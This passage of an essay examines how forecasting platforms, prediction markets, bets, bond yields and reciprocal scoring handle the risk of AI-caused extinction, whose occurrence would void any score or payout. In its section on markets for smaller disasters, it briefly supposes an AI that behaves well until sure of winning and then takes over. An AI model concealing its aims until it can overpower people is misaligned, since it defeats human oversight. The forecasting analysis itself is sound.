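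An AI safety researcher could face both pressures. If an AI accident kills a thousand people, journalists will look for whoever predicted it, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate the risk. After human extinction, nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast.

Lerch and colleagues also describe scores that focus on some outcomes without rewarding dishonesty. One of them, the conditional likelihood score, could partly solve the problem for AI forecasts. A forecaster who gives the milestone a 40% chance would report 28% for the milestone with survival, 59.4% for survival without the milestone, and 12.6% for a catastrophe. The platform would divide the 28% by the 87.4% total chance of survival and score the resulting 32%. The forecaster could then report the risk of catastrophe honestly without losing points. If the platform also asked how the 12.6% divides between catastrophes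 with the milestone (12%) and without it (0.6%), readers could add the 12% to the 28% to recover the 40%.

Conditioning the score on no catastrophe removes the penalty for honesty about the catastrophe but doesn't reward it. A forecaster could report a 1% or 50% chance of catastrophe and get the same score, provided the ratio of the other two probabilities stayed the same. The censored likelihood score does penalize errors in the total probability of the excluded outcomes, but somebody would have to apply that penalty after the catastrophe.

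A different remedy is to choose the questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested AI models' forecasts of events in simulated worlds, including a city-building game. They replayed each world 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of every event, then used these estimates to select the rare events. This method could score forecasts of a catastrophe, even one that killed every simulated inhabitant, because the scorers are outside the simulation. But results from a city-building game don't show whether a forecast about real AI is right.

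### Correcting for missing outcomes

Several recent papers try to correct scores for missing outcomes. Boeken and colleagues discuss a method that divides each score by the probability that the organizer could observe it, so that rarely observed cases count for more. In the 40% example, a platform could divide each score by the corresponding chance of survival, which is 0.7 for Yes and 0.99 for No. This cancels the survival chances in the expected penalty, so the best report is 40% again.

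The platform would have to know both survival chances. If it put civilization's chance of surviving the milestone at 90%, and the forecaster still put it at 70%, the forecaster's best report would be only 34%. The method fails for an extinction question because the platform would have to divide by zero. Boeken and colleagues add that the organizer needs either exact weights or an unbiased way to estimate them, and that it is unclear whether such an estimation method exists.

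Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, consider patients whose records end before the event being forecast. Their method cuts the forecast off in the same way as the record, then compares the two. The method is proper if, given what is known about the patient, the time when the record ends is independent of the time of the event. In one example, a model trained on hospital records forecasts kidney injury in intensive care, and a patient's record ends at discharge or death. The independence assumption may fail if very sick patients are more likely both to suffer kidney injury and to die.

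This problem is worse in AI forecasting because the milestone itself may end the record. Jonkers and colleagues warn that when independence fails, the best-scoring forecast need not be the true one, and that the data alone generally can't show how large the distortion is. More forecasts or a longer record wouldn't solve this. The platform would need a separate estimate of how likely the milestone is to cause a catastrophe, which is one of the things people disagree about most.

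The platform also shouldn't take that estimate from the forecast it is scoring. Jonkers and colleagues tested five scores that calculate their corrections from each forecast. In one of four test conditions, three of those scores ranked the true forecast last among five forecasts.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) studies AI agents that report their chance of finishing a task and sometimes run out of steps before finishing. Its exact correction gives an unfinished run the average of the scores for success and failure, weighted by the chance that the agent would have succeeded. This works if the step limit is fixed in advance, but can fail if a monitor stops runs because they are going badly. The second case is closer to a dangerous AI ending a forecasting tournament.

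When nobody knows the chance of success, Raghu and colleagues count unfinished runs as failures, and they acknowledge that this changes the probability being forecast. Under the same rule, the best report in the 40% example would be 28%, the chance that the milestone arrives and civilization survives to record it. But after a catastrophe, unlike after an unfinished computer run, nobody would be left to record the failure.

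### Metaculus' extinction question

Forecasters have known about this incentive for years. The best-known case is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) on Metaculus. By October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered it, and the combined forecast was 1%. One commenter recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, since survivors would collect as many points as possible and nobody else would care. They called this "pseudo humorous".

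*Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), an update to a collection of published risk estimates, reproduces the question's full text. In it, the question writer acknowledges that Metaculus points "won't be very valuable anymore" after extinction and asks people to "predict in good faith". A Metaculus representative later also encouraged forecasters, in an online discussion, to state their true beliefs on questions with this kind of biased incentive.

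Some experienced users doubted that everyone would comply. One very active forecaster found many of Metaculus's extinction estimates suspicious and hoped that people who talked about betting low were joking. Another thought several of those people were serious and enjoyed feeling clever for gaming the system. One reader decided to give the estimates less weight after learning of the problem. But another user pointed out that Metaculus's errors are easy to see because the site publishes its numbers and discussions. Other sources may have larger errors that nobody notices.

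The best reply to these suspicions is that the reward is too remote to matter. One user estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given forecaster will be alive, and a 15% chance that a living forecaster would still care about the score. The product is about 1 in 10,000. Someone else thought the chance of being alive was higher, and the three chances may well be related, since a future that goes very well could include much longer lives.

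Forecasters have little to gain by understating the risk. Someone who believes the risk is 7% and reports 1% throughout gains about nine points if humanity survives. At odds of 1 in 10,000, that gain is worth less than a thousandth of a point today, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh it. Such a remote reward also gives people almost no reason to think hard about the question, so the forecast may be careless as well as biased.

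Questions with earlier deadlines are more exposed to this problem, as the user who made this reply acknowledged. Metaculus's question about extinction within five years of AGI is scheduled to resolve in January 2036. Most of today's forecasters should be alive then if humanity is, so the nine points are a realistic reward. Because extinction cancels the score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 7% expects to gain about eight points by reporting 1% instead. If someone could still score the question after an extinction, the same forecaster would expect to lose about 11 points.

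Nobody seems to have measured how much this incentive lowers real forecasts. The 2021 copy of the question has a median of 1% and a mean of 7%, so a minority must have answered much higher than the rest. This could happen if most people were gaming the score and a few were honest, but also if most people honestly thought extinction very unlikely. Comparing questions doesn't settle it either. Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100, and plenty of people would survive such a disaster to score the forecasts. But extinction should have a much lower probability even without the incentive.

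Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning forecasters to ordinary scoring or to a method that pays them before the outcome, such as reciprocal scoring, and comparing their answers about extinction. They would also need a control question about something harmless, to check whether the payment method changes forecasts for other reasons.

### Leaderboards

Suppose Metaculus asks every January whether AI will kill everyone that year. One forecaster always answers 10% and another always answers 1%. For each year without a catastrophe, the first scores about 85 points and the second about 99. After five such years, the second leads by about 69 points.

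Some of this lead is deserved. On Metaculus' scale, 100 points correspond to a factor of two in probability, so 69 points correspond to 1.61 to 1. Under ordinary updating, five years without a catastrophe favour a 1% annual hazard over a 10% annual hazard by the same ratio. This is weak evidence, but a leaderboard still ranks one forecaster first and the other second because of it.

The 10% forecaster can never win, even if the real hazard is 10% a year. In that case there is a 41% chance that AI kills everyone within the five years, and then nobody publishes a ranking. In the other 59% of cases the 1% forecaster is ahead. Every leaderboard that anyone reads on such questions will therefore favour people who predicted survival, and a forecaster who mainly wants to win does best by reporting a number near zero, whatever they believe.

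If a platform gives more weight to people with good track records, those who gave low probabilities of extinction will have more influence over the next estimate of extinction risk. The platform can avoid this by leaving extinction questions out when it calculates rankings and weights.

If a catastrophe would cancel the score, forecasters would have to be judged by their record on other questions, which is an imperfect substitute. Lee and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on unlikely long-run risks. In their tests on a strategy game, nine of the 24 AI models beat a simple base rate on rare events. Those nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, which lowered their scores on events that were not rare.

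## Reading market prices and making bets when a catastrophe would void the payout

Forecasters can enter a probability on Metaculus for free, but traders in a prediction market must put up money before they know the outcome. How much they should pay depends on whether a catastrophe would cancel the payout and on what they would otherwise do with the money.

### The breakeven price

Suppose a contract costs p dollars and pays $1 if an event E happens. A catastrophe X could come before the payout and make money worthless. Someone who buys the contract gains 1 − p if E happens without X, and loses p if neither happens. If X happens, the buyer is no worse off than someone who kept the cash, since both now hold nothing of value. The expected gain is therefore

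P(E and no X) × (1 − p) − P(no E and no X) × p

The breakeven price, at which the trader expects neither gain nor loss, makes this zero:

p = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

The numerator is the probability that E happens without X, so the breakeven price is the probability of E given no X. If a catastrophe would cancel a forecaster's score, the forecaster does best by reporting that same probability. For example, suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. The breakeven price is then 32 cents.

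The LessWrong post that called this effect an anthropic bias explains it with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and a roll of 1 cancels the bet and returns the stake. The chance of winning is 50%, but a trader can pay up to 60 cents without expecting a loss, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. Adding a 10% chance of cancellation independent of the die leaves this breakeven price at 60 cents. The post gives the expected profit on a contract bought at 51 cents as 9 cents, the gap between the price and the breakeven, but it is actually 7.5 cents because one roll in six cancels the bet.

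The post also applies the formula to a 2025 contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, priced at 9 cents. It starts from guesses of a 15% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of that year and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if it did, which give a 3% risk of extinction. An invasion would cut the chance of AGI to 1% and the risk of extinction to 0.2%. The price should then rise by a factor of 0.998/0.97, or about 1.03, from 9 cents to 9.27. That difference of about a quarter of a cent would probably not cover the cost of trading.

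Prices of one-year contracts of this kind barely move because the formula divides by the chance of survival, which is close to 1 over a year. With a 3% risk of extinction, no price can rise by more than about 3%, even if the event would eliminate that risk. The effect is larger over longer periods. If the ten-year risk is 30%, and a moratorium on AI has a 10% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 5%, a contract on the moratorium breaks even at 13.6 cents.

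Prices can fall further than they can rise. By the post's numbers, a contract on AGI arriving in 2025 would have been worth 12.4 cents instead of 15. This discount applies only if the catastrophe comes before the exchange pays. In the post's example, a president may press a button that launches every nuclear weapon exactly three weeks later. A contract on whether the president presses the button would pay out before the launch, so a trader should value it at nearly its full probability.

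### When the trader could have spent the stake

The formula assumes that money not spent on the contract would otherwise sit idle until the catastrophe. Many people who expect a catastrophe would rather spend it on a holiday or on trying to prevent the catastrophe. For them, the stake is therefore a real cost in every future, including those in which everyone dies.

Someone like this should pay at most the probability that E happens without X for Yes, which is 28 cents in the 40% example, and at most the probability that neither happens for No, which is 59.4 cents. An exchange creates a Yes and a No contract together for $1, so No costs 59.4 cents when Yes costs 40.6 cents. If Yes is priced between 28 and 40.6 cents, traders who share these probabilities and would otherwise spend the money have no reason to buy either side. They value the pair at only 87.4 cents because there is a 12.6% probability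 of a catastrophe that would void the payout.

A similar gap appears when a contract ties up money that could have earned interest. In mid-October 2026, the two-year US Treasury yield was 4.77% and the ten-year yield was 5.10% (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). At 5% a year, a dollar due in three years is worth 86 cents today, even with no risk of catastrophe.

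| What the trader would otherwise do with the stake | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it idle until the contract settles | 32 cents | 32 cents |
| Spend half of it before any catastrophe | 30 cents | 37 cents |
| Spend all of it before any catastrophe | 28 cents | 41 cents |
| Invest it at 5% a year for three years and not spend it | 28 cents | 41 cents |

The last two rows match by coincidence, but they show that a three-year wait can matter as much as a 12.6% risk of catastrophe. For a trader who would rather spend now and also wants 5% a year for waiting, the gap runs from 24 to 49 cents. An exchange that paid interest on stakes could remove the cost of waiting, but it could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe.

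The post accepts that a bet ties up money, and suggests borrowing the stake so that the bettor has to repay it only if the world survives. This helps if the lender isn't worried about a catastrophe. A lender who sees the same 12.6% risk, and could otherwise spend the money, would want about $1.14 back for each dollar. The borrower could then pay at most 28 cents for Yes again.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which money still matters. This result connects the 28 cents and the 32 cents. Suppose a bond that pays $1 on the contract's settlement date costs 87.4 cents, purely because of the catastrophe risk. Dividing 28 by 87.4 gives 32%. The futures that drop out include human extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs another dollar, so a trader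 in AI contracts should count both as X.

### AI milestone contracts and extinction markets

Disagreements between traders can push people who are worried about AI out of the market. Suppose one trader gives the milestone a 40% chance and thinks AI is safe. Another gives it a 60% chance but expects half of those arrivals to be fatal. If both would otherwise spend the money, the first will pay up to 40 cents for Yes and the second only 30. When Yes trades at 40 cents, the second trader won't buy No either, since No is worth buying only when Yes costs more than 60. The trader who thinks the milestone is more likely therefore stays out, and the price mostly reflects the views of people who aren't worried about AI.

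Interpreting such a price also requires knowing how the exchange handles a disruption that people survive. Suppose AGI has a 36% chance of arriving on schedule, and there is a 10% chance that a war first makes the question impossible to settle. If the exchange refunds everyone after a war, Yes is worth 40 cents, because the bet counts in only 90% of futures (36/90). If the exchange settles the contract as No, Yes is worth 36 cents. If it settles at the last traded price, Yes is worth something between the two, because traders will have seen the war coming and lowered the price.

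Contracts on extinction are the extreme case, because Yes is worth nothing to its buyer however likely extinction is. The LessWrong post gives this as a likely reason why neither Polymarket nor Kalshi offered an extinction contract in 2025, since anyone could buy No without risking a loss. But No ties up money until the contract ends. If a contract runs to the end of 2040 and No pays $1, someone who is certain humanity will survive and can earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 50 cents for it. The price of Yes could therefore be anywhere below about 50 cents without offering anyone a good trade.

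Manifold has many such markets because its users risk only mana, its play money. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists one on how AI will kill everyone if it does, where a "slow squeeze" on resources was ahead of an engineered pandemic. A commenter there described these markets as "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, because the prices show what users want to say, weighted by how much mana they are willing to spend to say it. Kendiukhov also lists questions that people can settle while they are still alive, such as whether countries will agree to a moratorium on AGI by the end of 2033.

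The problem also applies to events less severe than extinction. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, pointed out that a prediction market can't be used to judge the chance of its own bankruptcy or of an attack that destroys its servers.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

One solution is to pay the person who expects a catastrophe up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that AI will cause human extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world has survived if there are "still biological humans running around" on the Earth's surface.

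If Yudkowsky spends the money at once and values a dollar the same now as in 2030, the bet is good for him when he puts the chance of doom above 50%, because he gets $100 for certain and has less than a 50% chance of repaying $200. But he could also have borrowed $100 from a bank, and a catastrophe would wipe out that debt too. If the bank's interest rate is lower than the bet's, the loan is better whatever he believes about AI. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below that.

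The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. Another commenter thought the most important question was whether both men would remember to settle in 2030. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had noticed that Caplan always won his bets, while Yudkowsky kept losing his own, and he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival.

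Caplan made a second bet in 2026, paying Greg Colbourn $250 up front in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Caplan (2026) notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the money now doubles in under four years. That is a real return of at least 19% a year, far more than most borrowers pay. Colbourn's acceptance of these terms is better evidence that he is worried, though an earlier and larger bet shows that he had other motives too.

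In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who gives mainly to animal welfare charities, made a bet with Colbourn by sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they will send €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Grilo put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, so his main risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay. He calculated that he would do better than the stock market if he received at least 60% of the promised money. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, and that €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028.

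One critic objected that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 and repaid around €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks turned him down because his income was small and irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and could force a sale if prices fell. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious. Other critics thought this made the bet less useful as evidence, because the terms a person accepts when paying extra for publicity don't reflect only how likely they think a catastrophe is.

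Securing the repayment is harder. An optimist like Grilo is safest if the pessimist locks up the €20,000 in advance. But then the pessimist receives €10,000 and loses the use of €20,000, so they have less to spend before the catastrophe than if they had never bet. The bet gives a pessimist extra money only if the optimist trusts them to pay later, when they may have spent everything. It therefore works best for small sums between people with reputations to protect.

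Grilo later offered a bet with no upfront payment. He would pay $10,000 in January 2025 dollars if Metaculus' question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and otherwise receive the same amount. One person he hoped would accept replied that money would be almost useless to him right after such an announcement. Suppose superintelligence has probability p of arriving by the deadline, and the money would be worthless in half of the futures where it does. Someone betting on superintelligence should accept only if p/2 is greater than 1 − p, so p must be above 67%. If the money would be worthless in nine out of ten of those futures, p must be above 91%. Grilo suggested moving the deadline back until the bet was attractive again. This works if the money would be worthless in half of those futures, but it can't help someone who expects the money to be worthless whenever the AI arrives.

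### Tickets to a refuge

A place in a shelter becomes more valuable in a catastrophe, even as money loses its value. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* describes Hanson's proposal to trade tickets for such places. In his example, a refuge in a mine holds years of food, forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Each ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. Speculators can buy tickets years ahead and sell them before any disaster, so they can profit from a correct warning while money still has value.

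The price of a ticket would also depend on how rich people are and how much they like living in a mine. Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic resort that gives little protection. In Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, the indicator is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. People could also trade tickets that are valid only if, say, a government starts a geoengineering program. If that number is higher for those tickets than for tickets valid only without the program, traders expect the program to make disaster more likely.

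The ratio still depends on both the chance of disaster and the quality of the refuge. Suppose a week at the resort is worth $500, the chance of a disaster that week is 1 in 10,000, and the refuge would save half of the guests who would otherwise die. If guests value their lives at $10 million, the protection is worth another $500 and the ratio is 2. But the ratio would also be 2 if the chance of disaster were 1 in 20,000 and the refuge saved everyone.

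*Bets on an Extreme Future* objects that tickets are relevant only if shelters can help, the holder has time to reach one, and people still honor tickets. Hanson replies that a substantial chance of tickets being honored is enough, and that the policy comparison goes wrong only if this chance depends on the policy. When the catastrophe is caused by AI, the more serious problem is that shelters may not help. A mine might protect people from a pandemic, but probably not from an AI system determined to kill everyone and able to look for them. Traders who thought such an AI likely would pay nothing extra for the refuge, so a low ratio could mean either that AI is safe or that hiding from it is hopeless.

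### Markets on smaller disasters

Even with refuge tickets, people who underestimate the risk lose money only when the disaster comes, while people who overestimate it lose steadily. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests trading on survivable events that happen repeatedly, such as laboratory accidents or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. Traders would lose money on these bets whether they underestimated or overestimated the risk, and the exchange could pay the winners.

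Estimating the chance of extinction from markets on smaller disasters requires extrapolation. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. One Manifold user has created a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes to trace such a curve.

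Suppose one market gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills more than 1,000 people, and another gives a 5% chance of one that kills more than 10,000. If the probability keeps halving with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance that everyone dies is 0.08%, because there are 5.9 tenfold increases between 10,000 and 8 billion. If the second price were 4%, the estimate would be 0.02%, and if it were 6%, the estimate would be 0.29%. One large trade could move the price from 4 to 6 cents, which would raise the estimate by a factor of 16.

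The curve may also have the wrong shape. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter argued that predictions of AI catastrophe don't usually involve near misses, because an AI that improves itself fast enough wins at the first attempt. The reply was that near misses are absent mainly from analysts' scenarios, not from the real world. There have been plenty of small AI incidents by now. But an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning would cause few accidents beforehand, so markets on small disasters would be most reassuring when the danger was greatest. These markets are still useful for the disasters they directly cover, including those large enough for governments to care about.

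### Interest rates

Interest rates might show what investors believe about AI without anyone having to set up a bet. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make everyone rich, since an extra dollar would matter less to them later. Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, the three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

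A standard formula for the real interest rate is r = ρ + γg + h, where ρ is people's ordinary impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, h is the annual hazard of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a rise of one percentage point in r could mean an extinction hazard of 1% a year, which adds up to 26% over 30 years. It could also mean that consumption will grow half a point faster each year, and the interest rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

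Some evidence supports both parts of the formula. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. For extinction, they rely on research about how the risk of death affects saving. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue on theoretical grounds that extinction should have a stronger effect than ordinary mortality, because people who expect to die may still save for their descendants, but extinction leaves no descendants.

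Critics doubt that anyone has a reason to correct the interest rate if it is wrong. An investor who is sure that AI is coming can't profit from betting on it, because the winnings arrive when everyone is dead or money hardly matters. The investor can only spend more now, and one person's spending won't move the world's interest rates. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no financial analyst earns a living by finding out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. This objection is strong for small probabilities, but if a large share of savers came to expect doom, rates would rise even without speculators.

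Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier. On the simple formula, an average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless wealth, by 0.098 points. Either would be an odd effect of faster progress towards AGI.

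Other explanations don't require investors to believe that. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe this kind of explanation as one in which AI could enrich owners of risky assets and leave buyers of safe bonds worse off. Kung, Paron and a co-author argue instead, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion. If either explanation is right, interest rates could be low even if investors expect AGI soon.

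Interest rates are no longer low. In August 2026 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was above 3%, close to its highest since 2008, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. By early October the nominal ten-year yield had reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. By the 2023 argument, this might be a sign that investors now expect transformative AI.

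Much of the rise has other causes. Governments are running large deficits, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Borrowing on this scale pushes rates up even if the lenders expect nothing unusual from AI. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reported that the bank ING attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) cites a measure that identifies stronger expected growth as the main cause, but that growth need not come from AI.

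None of these accounts attributes the rise to fear of extinction. When an AI scare hit the bond market in mid-October, the ten-year yield fell to 5.10%, which Yardeni attributed to worries about growth. To infer a probability of AI catastrophe from a bond yield, a forecaster would first have to know whether bad news about AI raises or lowers yields.

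## Rewarding forecasts without waiting for the outcome

A bet can pay someone who expects a catastrophe in advance, but it needs a partner who disagrees and trusts them to pay later. Tournament organizers need a reward they can offer to everyone. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). It pays forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, and works as follows:

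1. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and randomly divides them into two groups that cannot talk to each other.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?"
3. The organizer finds the median answer in each group.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their answer and the other group's median.

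Suppose the prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between a forecaster's answer and the other group's median. If that median is 4%, an answer of 5% earns $99 and an answer of 10% earns $64. The organizer can pay within days, and the prize doesn't depend on whether humanity survives. Someone who believes the risk is 7%, and expects the other group to say 7% too, gains nothing by reporting 1%.

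The organizer can also ask about things nobody will ever observe, including the catastrophe-removed probability of a milestone, but must still specify which probability to predict. If both groups misread a vague condition in the same way, their answers will agree and they will still win prizes.

Squared distance is a poor measure for very small risks. If the other group's median is 0.1%, someone who answers 0.001% loses only one cent, even though that answer is too low by a factor of 100. For extinction questions, comparing the logarithms of the answers would be better.

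### When honest effort pays

Karger and colleagues explain the main difficulty with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that if all three forecasters give it, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone.

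Honest effort becomes the only equilibrium under two further conditions. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one person in the game always does the work, and everyone must expect that people who do the work will reach the same answer. An organizer can help meet the first condition by recruiting people who care about their reputations. The second is much harder to meet for AI risk, where well-informed people disagree by a factor of 100 or more.

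Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model of forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize. A forecaster's best answer is then a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. Each forecaster has only one private clue about the truth. That clue is also their best guess of what others will say, so they report it honestly.

Information that everyone shares changes this result. Suppose a famous survey puts a milestone in 2040, a forecaster's own research points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight. The forecaster's honest answer is 2035. But the other forecasters have all read the survey and have different private research, so their average will probably be closer to 2040. They also expect this of each other, so all the answers move further towards the survey. If everyone cares equally about the truth and the prize, this forecaster's best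 answer is 2037. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, the best answer is 2039, and if only the prize matters, it is 2040.

Lehmann illustrates the same problem with a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone paid to match other people's labels does better by writing "lynx", even if they recognize the species. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it also has to persuade their teammates, because one person can hardly move a median.

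Forecasters can also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group. Organizers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two. In a 2014 experiment on a related method by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, participants quickly settled on false answers that paid more than the truth. People who received a flat fee were more honest. The setup favored the flat fee, however, because participants played many rounds and telling the truth took no effort.

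Even honest groups can share a mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that agreement between teams does not guarantee that they are right. In one survey, wording the question in odds instead of percentages lowered the public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Two groups that saw the same wording could therefore agree almost perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of thousands.

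### The 2021 tests

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three reward schemes. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In another, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, five people won by lottery.

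The table shows the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower is better. The first measure uses only each person's middle estimate for each quantity, and the second also uses their low and high estimates.

| Group | People | Middle estimate | All estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
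| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the first measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring. It improved on the lottery group by 0.18 standard deviations, about a third of the gap between that group and the superforecasters. On the second, it did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This matters for forecasting catastrophe risk, which depends on how well people judge extreme outcomes.

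Lehmann points out that this did not quite test the method, because the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters rather than a second group like themselves. They may well have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth, in which case their best strategy was to look for the truth. The superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes, which nobody can do on a question about extinction.

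A second test was closer to the real method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts of deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Afterwards, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

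Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods, finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. Most are so complicated that researchers don't explain them and just tell participants that honesty pays best. This assurance often makes people more honest, but it would presumably work just as well if no method were used.

The evidence is better for simple methods. Lehmann cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Reciprocal scoring is also easy to explain, which is a good reason to keep testing it. It should be compared with simply asking people what they think, since extinction forecasts can't be scored in the ordinary way.

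### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and argued about them in teams. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

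The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the probability of AI extinction at 0.088%. People who understand the arguments well enough to predict others may also see less danger. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, which gives anyone with a common opinion an advantage under reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who correctly believed the risk was 20% would have had to ignore that belief to predict a median of 0.38%. Forecasters can therefore score well by understanding the group, even if the group is wrong.

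In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI or something equally transformative arrives by 2070. They gave that only a 13% chance, which explains part of their low estimate. But even if they had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have been a third of the experts' 3%. They must also have thought advanced AI was less dangerous, or easier to control, than the experts did.

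Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI progress:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on the MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
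| Score reached on the QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
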